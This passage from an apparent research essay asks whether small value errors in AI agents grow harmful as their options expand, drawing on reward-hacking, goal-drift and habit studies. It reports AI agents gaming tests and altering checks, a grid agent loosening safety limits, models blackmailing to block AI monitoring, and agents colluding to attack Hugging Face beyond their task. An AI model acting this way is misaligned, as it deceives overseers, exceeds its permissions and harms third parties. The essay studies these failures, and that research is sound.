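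The type of error seems to matter. Four of the proxies included everything in the true reward but gave some part the wrong weight, which makes them the closest to V + δW. Only one of these, which penalized lane changes too little, did harm as networks grew, compared with four of the five proxies that measured the wrong thing or covered too narrow an area. Nine proxies are too few to establish a rule, and one of the apparently harmless weightings, in *Riverraid*, lowered the true reward when training continued for longer.

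Pan and colleagues also tested the effect of a larger set of options directly, by varying how precisely an agent could control a car's acceleration. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. The agent was therefore finding different ways to earn about the same proxy reward that were worse for the designer.

A strong correlation between the proxy and the true reward gave little protection. In most of the harmful cases, the two were still positively correlated across the trained agent's runs. The correlation describes only how the agent already behaves, so it does not show what the agent would do with an option it has not tried.

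Pan and colleagues then tested whether they could spot a harmful agent by comparing its actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Each of the three detectors they describe in detail scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%. Some did well on other tasks.

These experiments trained each agent from scratch on a faulty reward, so they do not show that a drive can survive training on a correct reward. They also compare separate agents rather than following one agent from training into deployment. They do support the claim that having more options can, but often doesn't, turn a tolerable error into a serious one.

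### Limits on optimization

If the harm comes from what an agent can do with new options, one remedy is to limit how far it pursues them. In the hoarding example, a rule that the agent may keep at most 100 units would make it spend 9,900 of its 10,000. This would raise V from 10 to 99.5 without changing the agent's values.

This rule requires the designer to know what the agent hoards. A more general method penalizes the agent for departing from a trusted base policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study such a penalty in a model where unrestricted optimization is disastrous. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold no higher than what an agent could achieve knowing nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes. Such an agent might be a robot with an untrained network, which would probably fall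 over and be useless but safe.

They imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which sensors trigger when readings become unsafe. The agent reduces the number of cuts by loosening the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could forbid these tricks, but there are too many others to list in advance.

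Under the theorem's assumptions, a proxy that prevents catastrophe would need an enormous amount of information about the designer's wishes. The basic version assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows an agent to generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. By contrast, an agent that maximizes V + δW with a small δ judges nearly every outcome almost correctly, so the theorem does not imply that a small valuation error leads to catastrophe.

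A more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that limited optimization can still be useful. However little information the proxy may contain, the agent can do better than the uninformed baseline with some proxy and some level of optimization pressure. The result requires that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

The penalty works much like the entropy bonus. Each policy's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(λ × proxy score), where the optimization pressure λ takes the place of 1/τ. At low pressure, optimizing any proxy that tends to be higher for better policies helps. As pressure increases, probability concentrates on the rare policies with very high proxy scores, which may be bad.

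Suppose the delivery robot's base policy nearly always takes 10 litres and makes the trip, but parks at a 1,000-litre depot one time in a million. Under V + δW with δ = 0.2, parking scores 200 and the trip scores 102. The robot parks about 2% of the time at λ = 0.1 and more than 99% of the time at λ = 0.2. A safe level of pressure therefore exists, but the theorem does not provide a way to find it. Marklund and colleagues also point out that limiting what an agent can do limits the value it can produce.

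Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider restricting the agent's side effects instead. If their robot can hold constant every attribute that the proxy omits, any increase in a suitably chosen proxy also increases true utility. But the robot must then avoid affecting an unknown and presumably large set of attributes, which they regard as a fundamentally difficult problem.

They also let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot may waste resources, the person can guarantee no loss only by switching it off immediately. If it never wastes resources, she can give it a proxy made up of the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. Small changes then improve her utility, unless all the attributes matter equally. She must replace the proxy before the robot has changed the world too much, so the guarantee fails if the robot works faster than she can respond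 or prevents her from intervening.

### Delegating only some tasks

A designer can also restrict which decisions the agent makes without changing its methods. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should hand a decision to an agent whose values differ from hers. The answer depends on how well the agent's values match hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, or the range of actions open to it.

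They prove that willingness to delegate every possible decision requires nearly perfect alignment. If V favours option A but V + δW favours option B, a person facing only those two options does better by choosing for herself, so she can rationally delegate everything only if no such pair exists. More exactly, once she knows the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must share each of her strict preferences. The proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, is certain of its own beliefs and values, and may face a sufficiently rich set of decisions.

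An agent fails this condition if it ever chooses worse than the person would, however little she loses as a result. The delivery robot fails because of its extra tenth of a litre, although the loss is only 0.01 per trip. A person might reasonably accept that loss if the robot is better than she is at finding a route.

Delegating particular kinds of task is therefore much easier to justify. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the benefit of having more options with boxes that contain uncertain payoffs. Alice can open any of three boxes, while Bob can open those three and two better ones. They have the same values and beliefs, and both leave a box closed if its average payoff is negative. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns an average of 0.67 and Bob earns 1.9. Alice would gain by delegating to Bob even if he charged her a fee of 1 each time.

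Reach can also make delegation much worse, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a sixth box, which only Bob can open, always loses Alice 50 but gives Bob 2,000 units of something he likes with δ = 0.05. The box scores 50 for Bob, so he opens it. If all six boxes are equally likely, Alice's average payoff falls from 1.9 to about −6.8. Bob's values were just as flawed when he had five boxes, but none of those contained anything he liked and Alice did not.

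Confining an agent to suitable tasks works only if the designer can tell which tasks are suitable. The hoarding agent is harmless with budgets up to 100 units, but a designer who does not know δ cannot calculate that limit. She could instead raise the budget gradually and watch what the agent does. At 121 units, it would keep 21 and lose only 9% of the possible V, so she would see the problem before the loss became severe.

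The robot near the fuel depot would give no such warning, because it makes the trip as usual when the depot holds 510 litres and abandons it when the depot holds 511. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person could learn by trial and error which agents to trust, but add that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Expanding the options gradually is safest when the designer can undo the first failure or test the larger set in a simulation.

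## Whether an agent revises a stale value when the cost rises

The argument's fifth premise is that nothing corrects the error in time. The most serious objection is that the agent itself will correct it. If the agent tolerates the error only because it does little harm, the agent should reconsider when the harm grows.

Suppose the delivery robot can work out afresh how much fuel it needs, at a cost of c in time and computing power. If its liking for fuel grows in proportion to the stakes, k, it loses kδ²/2 on each trip by carrying on as before. Reconsidering pays when this loss is greater than c, which means

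k > 2c/δ²

With c = 1 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 200.

| Stakes (k) | Loss from carrying on | Better choice | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | Carry on | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.5 | Carry on | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | Reconsider | 1 |
| 10,000 | 50 | Reconsider | 1 |

An agent that follows this rule never loses more than c on a trip, however high the stakes. It can do better if one reconsideration improves many later trips. Over n trips, reconsidering is worthwhile when nkδ²/2 is greater than c, so even at k = 1 the robot should reconsider if it expects to make more than 200 trips. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks cannot spread c over many trips.

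A general result in economics supports the objection. In *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the Le Chatelier principle*, Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2024) consider an agent whose choice was the best one until circumstances changed in favour of a higher choice. Changing the choice has a cost, which never falls as the change gets larger. The agent's first response then lies somewhere between its old choice and the new best one, and under further assumptions its choice moves closer to the new best one over time. A series of short-lived decision-makers would move in the same direction, though perhaps more slowly.

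However, the agent in this result moves towards the peak of its own objective, so if that objective is V + δW, it ends up in the wrong place.

### What the agent needs

To correct its error, the robot needs a standard that leaves out the liking for fuel. If it judges by V + δW, taking the extra fuel scores kδ²/2 more than taking the right amount, so it would see the correction as a loss. The designer would gain the same amount from the correction. At k = 200 and δ = 0.1, that amount is 1.

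The agent must also notice that it is losing something, and higher stakes do not always make this easier. Suppose the value of a trip varies randomly with a standard deviation of k, so that chance variation grows in proportion to the loss. At δ = 0.1, the average loss per trip is 0.5% of that standard deviation, whether k is 1 or 200. By the earlier calculation, detecting it takes about 80,000 trips by the flawed robot and as many by a perfect one. At k = 200, the flawed robot would have lost 80,000 by then. An agent can reconsider sooner if it knows the stakes have risen, but not if it learns only from its results.

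Deciding when to reconsider also takes computation. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) point out that an agent faces an infinite regress if it must first calculate how much it would gain by calculating. They propose that the brain avoids this by keeping a running record of how much reward habit and planning have each earned in a given task, and subtracting a fixed penalty from planning's score. An artificial agent that worked like this could still go wrong, because the record is itself a cached value. If planning made no difference in training, it would score lower than habit, and would continue to do so for a while after it had become worthwhile.

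Finally, the agent needs enough attempts to correct the stale value. Suppose it has a stored value of 1 for an action that is now worth 0, while an alternative is worth 0.5. Each time it tries the action, it moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the result. After seven attempts the stored value is 0.48, and the agent switches to the alternative. If the first attempt causes a crash, the agent can't make the other six attempts it needs to correct the value.

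### People plan more when planning pays

*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017) provides the best evidence for the objection. Participants played a space-travel game that offered them one of two pairs of spaceships in each round. Both pairs served the same two planets, and each ship always flew to the same planet. The rewards on the planets drifted over time.

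A participant who plans can use a reward earned with one pair of ships to choose between the other pair, because she knows where each ship goes. A participant who relies on cached values has to learn about each ship separately. The researchers used this difference to estimate how much weight each person gave to planning, from 0 (none) to 1 (planning alone). At the start of each round, a cue showed whether rewards would be five times as large as usual.

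Among 98 participants, the median weight on planning rose from 0.65 at low stakes to 0.87 at high stakes. The lowest quarter of weights were near zero at low stakes and 0.48 or less at high stakes, so many people still relied heavily on cached values when the stakes were high.

To test whether people simply try harder when a prize is large, the researchers gave 100 other participants an older version of the game, in which each ship reaches its usual planet only 70% of the time. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), an earlier paper by the same team, had found that planning earns no more reward than habit in this version. Higher stakes did not significantly increase planning here. Participants had noticed the stakes, because they chose the options they valued more highly more consistently when the stakes were higher. People seem to have planned more only where planning helped.

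Patzelt, Kool and colleagues report in *Incentives Boost Model-Based Control Across a Range of Severity* that larger rewards also increase planning in people with psychiatric symptoms of varying severity. But the effect may depend on having attention to spare. In another experiment that Kool and colleagues describe, participants sometimes had to hold two numbers in mind while they played, and on those rounds they showed virtually no sign of planning. The cost of reconsidering, c, is therefore higher when an agent is busy, which may be when the stakes are highest.

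An older theory implies that stakes should make no difference. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain follows whichever system it expects to be more accurate in the circumstances. Multiplying every reward by five leaves the accuracy of both systems unchanged, so the space game is evidence that this theory doesn't fully explain how people behave. But an engineer could build an agent that works this way, and it would trust a well-practised cached value at any stakes until something made it uncertain of that value.

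The space game met all the conditions for correction. Participants wanted the reward throughout, they saw a cue showing the stakes before they chose, and no mistake was final. The game shows that people can respond sensibly to rising stakes under these conditions, but it provides no evidence about what happens without them.

### When more effort does not help

The threshold of 200 holds only if reconsidering always gives the right answer. If reconsidering succeeds with probability p, it is worthwhile only when k is above 2c/(pδ²). With a one in ten chance of success, the threshold rises to 2,000.

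For some mistakes, p appears to be very low. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people commonly get wrong. Some students could earn $1.30 for a correct answer, and others could earn $130, more than their typical monthly income.

In one problem, a disease affects 1% of women. A test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with the disease and 95 without it test positive, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having the disease. Most people give a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is.

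Students who could earn $130 spent about 40% longer on the problems. They did significantly better on only one of the six types of task, a pair of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people answer 10. The higher payment raised the share of correct answers to these questions from 38% to about 48%. When the researchers stated problems like the one about the disease in percentages, the share of correct answers stayed at around 10%. Error rates at the highest pay ranged from 40% to 90% across the tasks.

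Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people overrule a first impression but doesn't give them the right way of looking at a problem. Similarly, an agent that has a correct method but skipped it can fix a stale value by using that method, but an agent that never learned that shields stop being useful when the monsters are gone could think for longer and still collect shields.

Trying harder may not prevent mistakes, even when the right answer is simple. In *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases in humans*, Algermissen and den Ouden studied the tendency to act when a reward is possible and hold back when a loss is possible. Their 55 participants learned whether to press a button for each of four coloured gems. For some gems, this tendency led to the wrong response, such as pressing when waiting would have earned points. When the researchers multiplied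 the points by five, participants responded more slowly, especially for these gems, but made just as many mistakes.

### Do habits survive devaluation?

Unlike these two studies, the devaluation test involves a means that has stopped being useful. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version, in which hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unappealing, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing it with nausea. When the rats return to the lever, pressing it produces no food, so they cannot learn anything new from the results. Rats that had moderate training press less for the devalued food, while rats that had extensive training keep pressing.

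This looks like a stale drive that grows stronger with practice. However, *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that researchers have sometimes failed to reproduce the effect of extensive training, even in rats.

The effect is much harder to find in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in a 2009 study of 31 participants, who pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, while those who had trained for one day pressed less. De Wit and colleagues later failed to produce the effect in five experiments, two of which closely followed the original.

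In another of the five experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised 6 times and the other 99 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. The extra practice did not make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal they no longer needed.

Two later attempts to repeat the 2009 study, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of extra training. But most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after either amount of training. Both teams concluded that one day was enough to form a habit.

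In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation: many participants still wanted the snack. They might have planned to eat it later, or thought that collecting more counted as doing well. The researchers therefore replaced snacks with money, and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Most of the 107 people they analysed stopped responding for it, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed the two earlier data sets and found that persistence there, too, depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

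Other tests of habit have had no more success. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) reversed the link between action and reward, so that responding prevented the reward, but this did not reveal habits.

People form habits but seem able to override them if they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly, but correctly when they had longer. Laboratory training may also be too short, since *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests that a measurable effect might take weeks or months of repetition.

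On balance, these studies support the objection as it applies to people. Someone who knows that a means has become useless, and has a moment to think, usually stops pursuing it. The rat experiments show that this ability is not universal, and the dispute over snacks shows that experimenters can easily mistake a lasting desire for a habit.

### What it costs supermarkets to change a price

Mankiw used menu costs, the costs of changing prices, to explain why firms tolerate slightly wrong prices rather than correcting them, but his argument was theoretical. In *The Magnitude of Menu Costs*, Levy, Bergen and colleagues (1997) measured these costs at five large American supermarket chains, using records of every step from printing a new label to checking it on the shelf.

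In four of the chains, the average store made about 3,900 price changes a week at $0.52 each. This came to $105,887 a year, which was only 0.7% of revenue but equal to 35% of the stores' net profit margin. Each week, the stores' costs rose on 800 to 1,000 products, and the stores promptly repriced 70% to 80% of these. Levy and colleagues conclude that repricing the rest immediately would have cost more than it earned.

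A law required the fifth chain to label every individual item with its price, which raised the cost of a price change to $1.33. The smallest error worth correcting is √(2c/k) under the threshold formula, so this chain should tolerate errors about 1.6 times as large as the other four do. It changed 6.3% of its prices each week, compared with 15.7% at the others. On 400 products that the law exempted, it changed 21% each week. The chains and products may differ in other ways, but both comparisons suggest that a higher cost of correction leaves more errors in place.

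The figures come from a company that sold electronic price labels, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But the supermarkets' managers found the figures similar to their own, and the figures leave out some costs, such as the time managers spend deciding on prices.

Supermarkets meet the objection's conditions because they want profit, they know when their costs rise, and they can change a price next week if they don't change it today. Their pricing errors therefore persist only while the errors are small. But Levy and colleagues mostly measured the cost of carrying out changes that a firm had already decided on. An agent with a stale value may have more trouble discovering that something needs to change than making the change.

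### Three cases

Whether rising costs lead to correction depends on where in the agent the error lies.

In the first case, the agent has the right goal but a stale estimate of how useful something is. The students with the disconnected electrodes did not value pressing pedals for its own sake, so learning that one pedal was useless was enough to correct their estimate of it. An artificial agent of this kind tends to correct itself if it meets the three conditions above.

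In the second case, the drive has become part of the standard the agent uses to judge its choices, as with Mill's lover of money. Reconsidering does not remove such a drive, and higher stakes give the agent no reason to change. By contrast, a person who craves cigarettes but wishes she didn't has a reason to get rid of the craving, even if she fails, because it affects what she does but is not part of the standard she judges it by.

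In the third case, the agent follows a fixed policy that maps situations to actions, without working out the consequences. The CoinRun agent that kept running through the wall its critic valued appears to be an example. Such an agent can't reconsider, so the error remains until someone trains it further.

The table shows how an agent of each kind should respond to four tests.

| Test | Stale estimate, right goal | Drive within the agent's standard | Fixed policy |
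|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it the means is now useless, without giving any reward | Stops | Carries on | Carries on |
| Give it longer to think | Makes fewer mistakes | Pursues the means more skilfully | No change |
| Block its usual route to the means | Looks for another way to the true goal | Looks for another way to the means | Repeats its usual moves or gets stuck |
| Make the means more expensive to pursue | Stops when the loss exceeds the cost of thinking | Stops when the loss in V exceeds δ times the gain in W | Carries on |

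The last test cannot identify a drive by itself, because agents in the first two cases both stop eventually, but it can measure a drive that the other tests have revealed. Suppose an agent makes a detour for a surplus key only when the detour lowers V by less than 0.1. If a key is one unit of W, δ is about 0.1. Similar estimates from several different tasks would be good evidence that the agent values keys, because we would not expect a fixed policy to stop at the same loss of V each time.

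The human studies suggest checking that the agent has understood and believed the news, and ruling out other reasons for it to carry on, such as expecting the means to become useful again. The agent must also get no feedback during the test. Otherwise it may stop because it has learned from new results, which can also update a cached value or a policy still in training.

Real agents probably combine planning with cached values. Most participants in the space game did, and the balance shifted from round to round. A fixed policy may also have learned in training to respond to certain kinds of news, in which case it will pass the first test for those kinds and fail it for others. These tests are easy to run on language models, since an experimenter can put the news in a prompt.

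### What further training can repair

Training can correct all three kinds of error if the reward is right and the agent regularly loses reward through its mistake. Higher stakes can help by increasing the gradient that corrects the error. The slope of the loss kδ²/2 is kδ, so for the same δ the gradient is 200 times as large at k = 200 as at k = 1. Methods that rescale rewards to a standard size lose this advantage.

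A stale estimate is the easiest error to repair. Kool and colleagues explain that when a road closes, a planner changes only that part of its map, and its other judgements adjust automatically. An agent with cached values has to relearn them through experience. Dyna, a design Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, avoids much of this relearning by letting the agent practise on experience simulated by its own model of the world. The agent can then update its cached values before it acts, without suffering real losses. This works only if the simulated rewards are right. If the agent's model of the reward includes δW, practice will strengthen the drive.

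Training can correct a drive or a fixed policy only if it includes enough situations in which pursuing the means lowers the reward. A small share of such situations made a large difference in CoinRun, but the mouse that ran to the corner needed a larger share. Training for longer on the same situations is therefore a poor remedy if they rarely or never expose the error.

An agent that behaves better in the new situations may still have the drive. If it loses reward by collecting surplus keys, it may come to value keys less, or it may learn an exception for mazes with few chests. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases until it met a new kind of surplus. An agent that judged by V + δW would also count the removal of its drive as a loss, so if it could recognize its training, it might leave the keys alone there and collect them elsewhere.

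Further training also cannot undo what the agent has already done, as when Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent drove its forest extinct.

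## What experiments and incidents with language models show

A language model's tendencies can come from its weights or its context window. Training sets the weights, which are numbers that stay the same in every conversation. The context window is the text available to the model while it works, including its instructions and a record of what it has done so far. A tendency that comes from the context disappears when a new conversation begins. The argument's first premise is about errors that training leaves behind, so only tendencies in the weights are evidence for it.

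As in the devaluation tests on rats and people, the model must also have information showing that the means is no longer useful. The closest experiments require a model to drop a temporary goal.

### Dropping a temporary goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each model the lasting goal of minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. As a step towards that goal, the model first had to maximize profit until it met a stated condition, such as the fund reaching a certain size. It then had to notice this, return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks.

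The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with profit phases of up to 64 trading quarters. They made sure each model ended this phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in stocks that suited the profit goal. They then observed the next ten quarters and calculated two scores, averaged over 20 runs.

- Drift through action is the fall in the share of available money that the model invests in low-emission stocks, compared with a model that had no profit phase.
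- Drift through inaction is the rise in the share of the final portfolio that remains in high-emission stocks, compared with the same baseline.

Suppose a model starts the second phase with $100 million in high-emission stocks and receives another $10 million each quarter. It puts all the new money into low-emission stocks but sells nothing, and prices stay the same. After ten quarters, half its portfolio is still in high-emission stocks. If the baseline model chooses perfectly, drift through action is 0 and drift through inaction is 0.5.

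All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and drifted only slightly through inaction after 64 quarters, when its context held over 90,000 tokens (word fragments). Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Haiku, for example, bought almost no high-emission stocks after the switch, but kept more of those it already held when the profit phase had been longer.

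The researchers also ran a version in which messages from investors and others pressed the models to keep seeking profit. In most of these runs, GPT-4o mini described a goal that did not match its instructions.

This looks like a means becoming an end, which Arike and colleagues call intrinsification. They describe their tests only as a way to study early signs of it, and their follow-up experiments suggest another cause. When they replaced the profit phase with one long message repeating a single token, drift was much lower in almost every case. When they instead replaced the model's own turns in that phase with random strings, drift rose with the number of random entries, even though the record no longer showed the model pursuing profit. The models seem to have continued whatever pattern filled their earlier turns. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically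 significant, so the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

If they are right, the weights contain a general tendency to copy earlier behaviour, and the attachment to profit comes from the context. The experiment also doesn't show how much this tendency hurts performance during training. The instructions required the model to pursue profit in the first phase, so doing so was not an error.

### Newer models and old holdings

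Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a similar test on newer models with the goals swapped, so that cutting emissions was the temporary means and profit was the lasting goal. They measured drift from the current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money

Drift is 0 when all the money is in the right stocks and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones. If a model corrects its mistakes, its drift can return to 0.

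Unlike GPT-4o mini, the newer models consistently recognized when the temporary goal had ended. Most of them drifted little after that, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble acting on the goal they had identified.

The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker model. GPT-4o mini managed the fund through a 32-quarter emissions phase and the ten quarters after it, then a newer model took over for ten more. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought drift down to 0. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

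When investing new money, these models correctly accounted for the fact that low-emission stocks no longer served their original purpose, but they left old holdings alone. This behaviour does not fit a liking for low-emission stocks and looks more like a failure to sell. If selling costs nothing, an agent that maximizes V + δW, where V is profit and W is the amount in low-emission stocks, should treat new money and old holdings alike, because a dollar in the wrong stock loses the same profit in either case.

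Unclear instructions can also make a model seem to drift from its goal. In another takeover test, GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when told outright that its budget included the stocks it already held.

Showing that the drift depends on cutting emissions having been a means requires a comparison in which the first goal was an end in itself. Menon and colleagues ran something close to this. Each model's only goal for 15 quarters was to maximize profit, and the researchers then edited its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Profit had been an end from the start, so old goals can persist without a means becoming an end. The comparison is loose, however, because the models may not have noticed the edit, whereas the instructions in the main test announced the switch in advance.

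### Does reinforcement learning strengthen instrumental goals?

Reinforcement learning can reward the same useful step thousands of times, so it might make models more likely to pursue that step for its own sake. Developers commonly use it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In Menon and colleagues' first takeover test, where profit was the goal throughout, reasoning models drifted less than standard ones. In the takeover test with a temporary goal, reasoning appeared to help Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Sonnet 4.5.

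These results show little about reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.5 is a single model that can run with its reasoning on or off, so comparing the two settings shows the effect of thinking before acting. The tests also measure whether a model follows its instructions, not how often it seeks money, information or control without being told to.

A better test would compare one model before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks where a means that helped in training is useless. It would also need a second copy of the model, trained for just as long on tasks where that means never helped. Without the second copy, researchers couldn't rule out that the first model pursued the means more often only because it had become more capable. None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison.

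### Cheating that spreads to new tasks

A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score through a loophole without doing the task. Training can build this tendency into the weights. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that a shortcut learned on one task can then become a general strategy of pursuing whatever an evaluator can be made to reward.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested this with arithmetic puzzles, each with a small program that checked the answer. A model could solve the puzzle or alter the files so that the check passed anyway. Training rewarded only passing the check, apart from a small reward for correct formatting. The researchers could separately measure whether the answer was right.

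The models first learned to imitate about 15,600 answers from a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2% of them. After the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on about 96% of puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B almost never did.

The researchers then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems and showed them some of the tests. Among solutions that passed these visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen2.5-7B had learned to disable the check in the puzzles, but in the programming problems the models wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their code. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a tendency to exploit the measure rather than one trick.

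Cheating can also spread between less similar tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training for sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

In both studies, the tendency is in the weights and persists beyond the tasks that produced it. But training rewarded the cheating, so neither study shows a small error that training failed to remove. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the design objective was wrong. Passing the visible tests may also still have been useful in the programming problems, since a model might reasonably expect someone to run them. In a devaluation test, researchers would tell the model that the visible tests are faulty and that only hidden ones count.

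### When cheating costs more in training

One of Khalifa and colleagues' remedies comes close to varying how much training penalizes a tendency. They gave a correct solution a reward of 1, a solution that cheated 1 − p, and a failure 0. A model that solves a puzzle honestly with probability s gets an average reward of s by trying, so cheating is still rewarded more when s is below 1 − p. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore narrows the puzzles on which cheating is rewarded more from those the model solves honestly less than 75% of the time to those it solves honestly less than 25% of the time.

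As the researchers raised the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of cheating on the programming problems fell from 38% to 15%. The tendency to cheat therefore carried over less when it was penalized more heavily in training, as one would expect from the argument's third premise. The remaining 15% is weak evidence that errors that reduce reward survive training, because cheating still earned reward on the hardest puzzles.

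Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries, so the model's behaviour before that stage mattered too. When the researchers removed the 1.2% of answers that involved cheating from the imitation data, Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever cheated during reinforcement learning, although cheating would have earned the full reward.

### Misconduct that was never a means

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves when it has no test to pass. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. They told the model about possible loopholes and rewarded it for passing the tests. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training.

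The researchers then tested the models in unrelated scenarios. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules to gain a larger role in the firm's trading. The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. This suggests that the cheating, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the worse behavior.

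Each scenario was a new conversation, so the change was in the weights. But neither blackmail nor framing a colleague had served any goal in training, so neither can be a strategy the model kept after it stopped being useful. It is also unknown how much either would have reduced reward in training, because the coding problems offered no opportunity for them.

Jose and Stastny found that when a short addition to the training prompts said cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but scored about the same in the other tests as models that had never learned to. Similar behaviour with the same reward can therefore produce different tendencies, so how much harm a behaviour does in training may not be enough to predict what carries over. The result may depend on the model and the set-up, since Jose and Stastny report that a similar study by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable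 benefit from such prompts.

They also tried to convey the message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described cheating more favourably, but after reinforcement learning its average misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the blackmail scenario, in which the documents had raised misconduct even before reinforcement learning. A model's descriptions of a behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to how learning that behaviour will change the model.

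### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Each agent had to obtain a secret code from a program by exploiting one specified weakness. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for about 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

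METR judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers. It used AI agents to analyse 100 of the participants that joined during the busiest hour. This analysis found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' work. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

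One possible explanation is that learning about scorers had often helped agents in training, so they came to seek such information for its own sake. It fits this explanation that many agents joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful, and that some kept investigating the scorer after concluding that their own result was lost. But the agents that kept investigating often reasoned that they were helping others, who could still use the information. A researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

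Direct pursuit of a high score explains more of the evidence. The agents had found a way to work out the secret codes, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code they had not obtained as instructed. Given that belief, information about the scorer was useful. At least one agent cancelled an experiment on the scorer because it judged the experiment more likely to spoil its own result than to improve it. This does not rule out a drive for information, because an agent with a weak drive might have made the same choice.

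The task may also have prompted the behaviour. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and some had large enough budgets to keep trying for days. Once they found the messages, they may have taken other agents' requests as instructions. But the original instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

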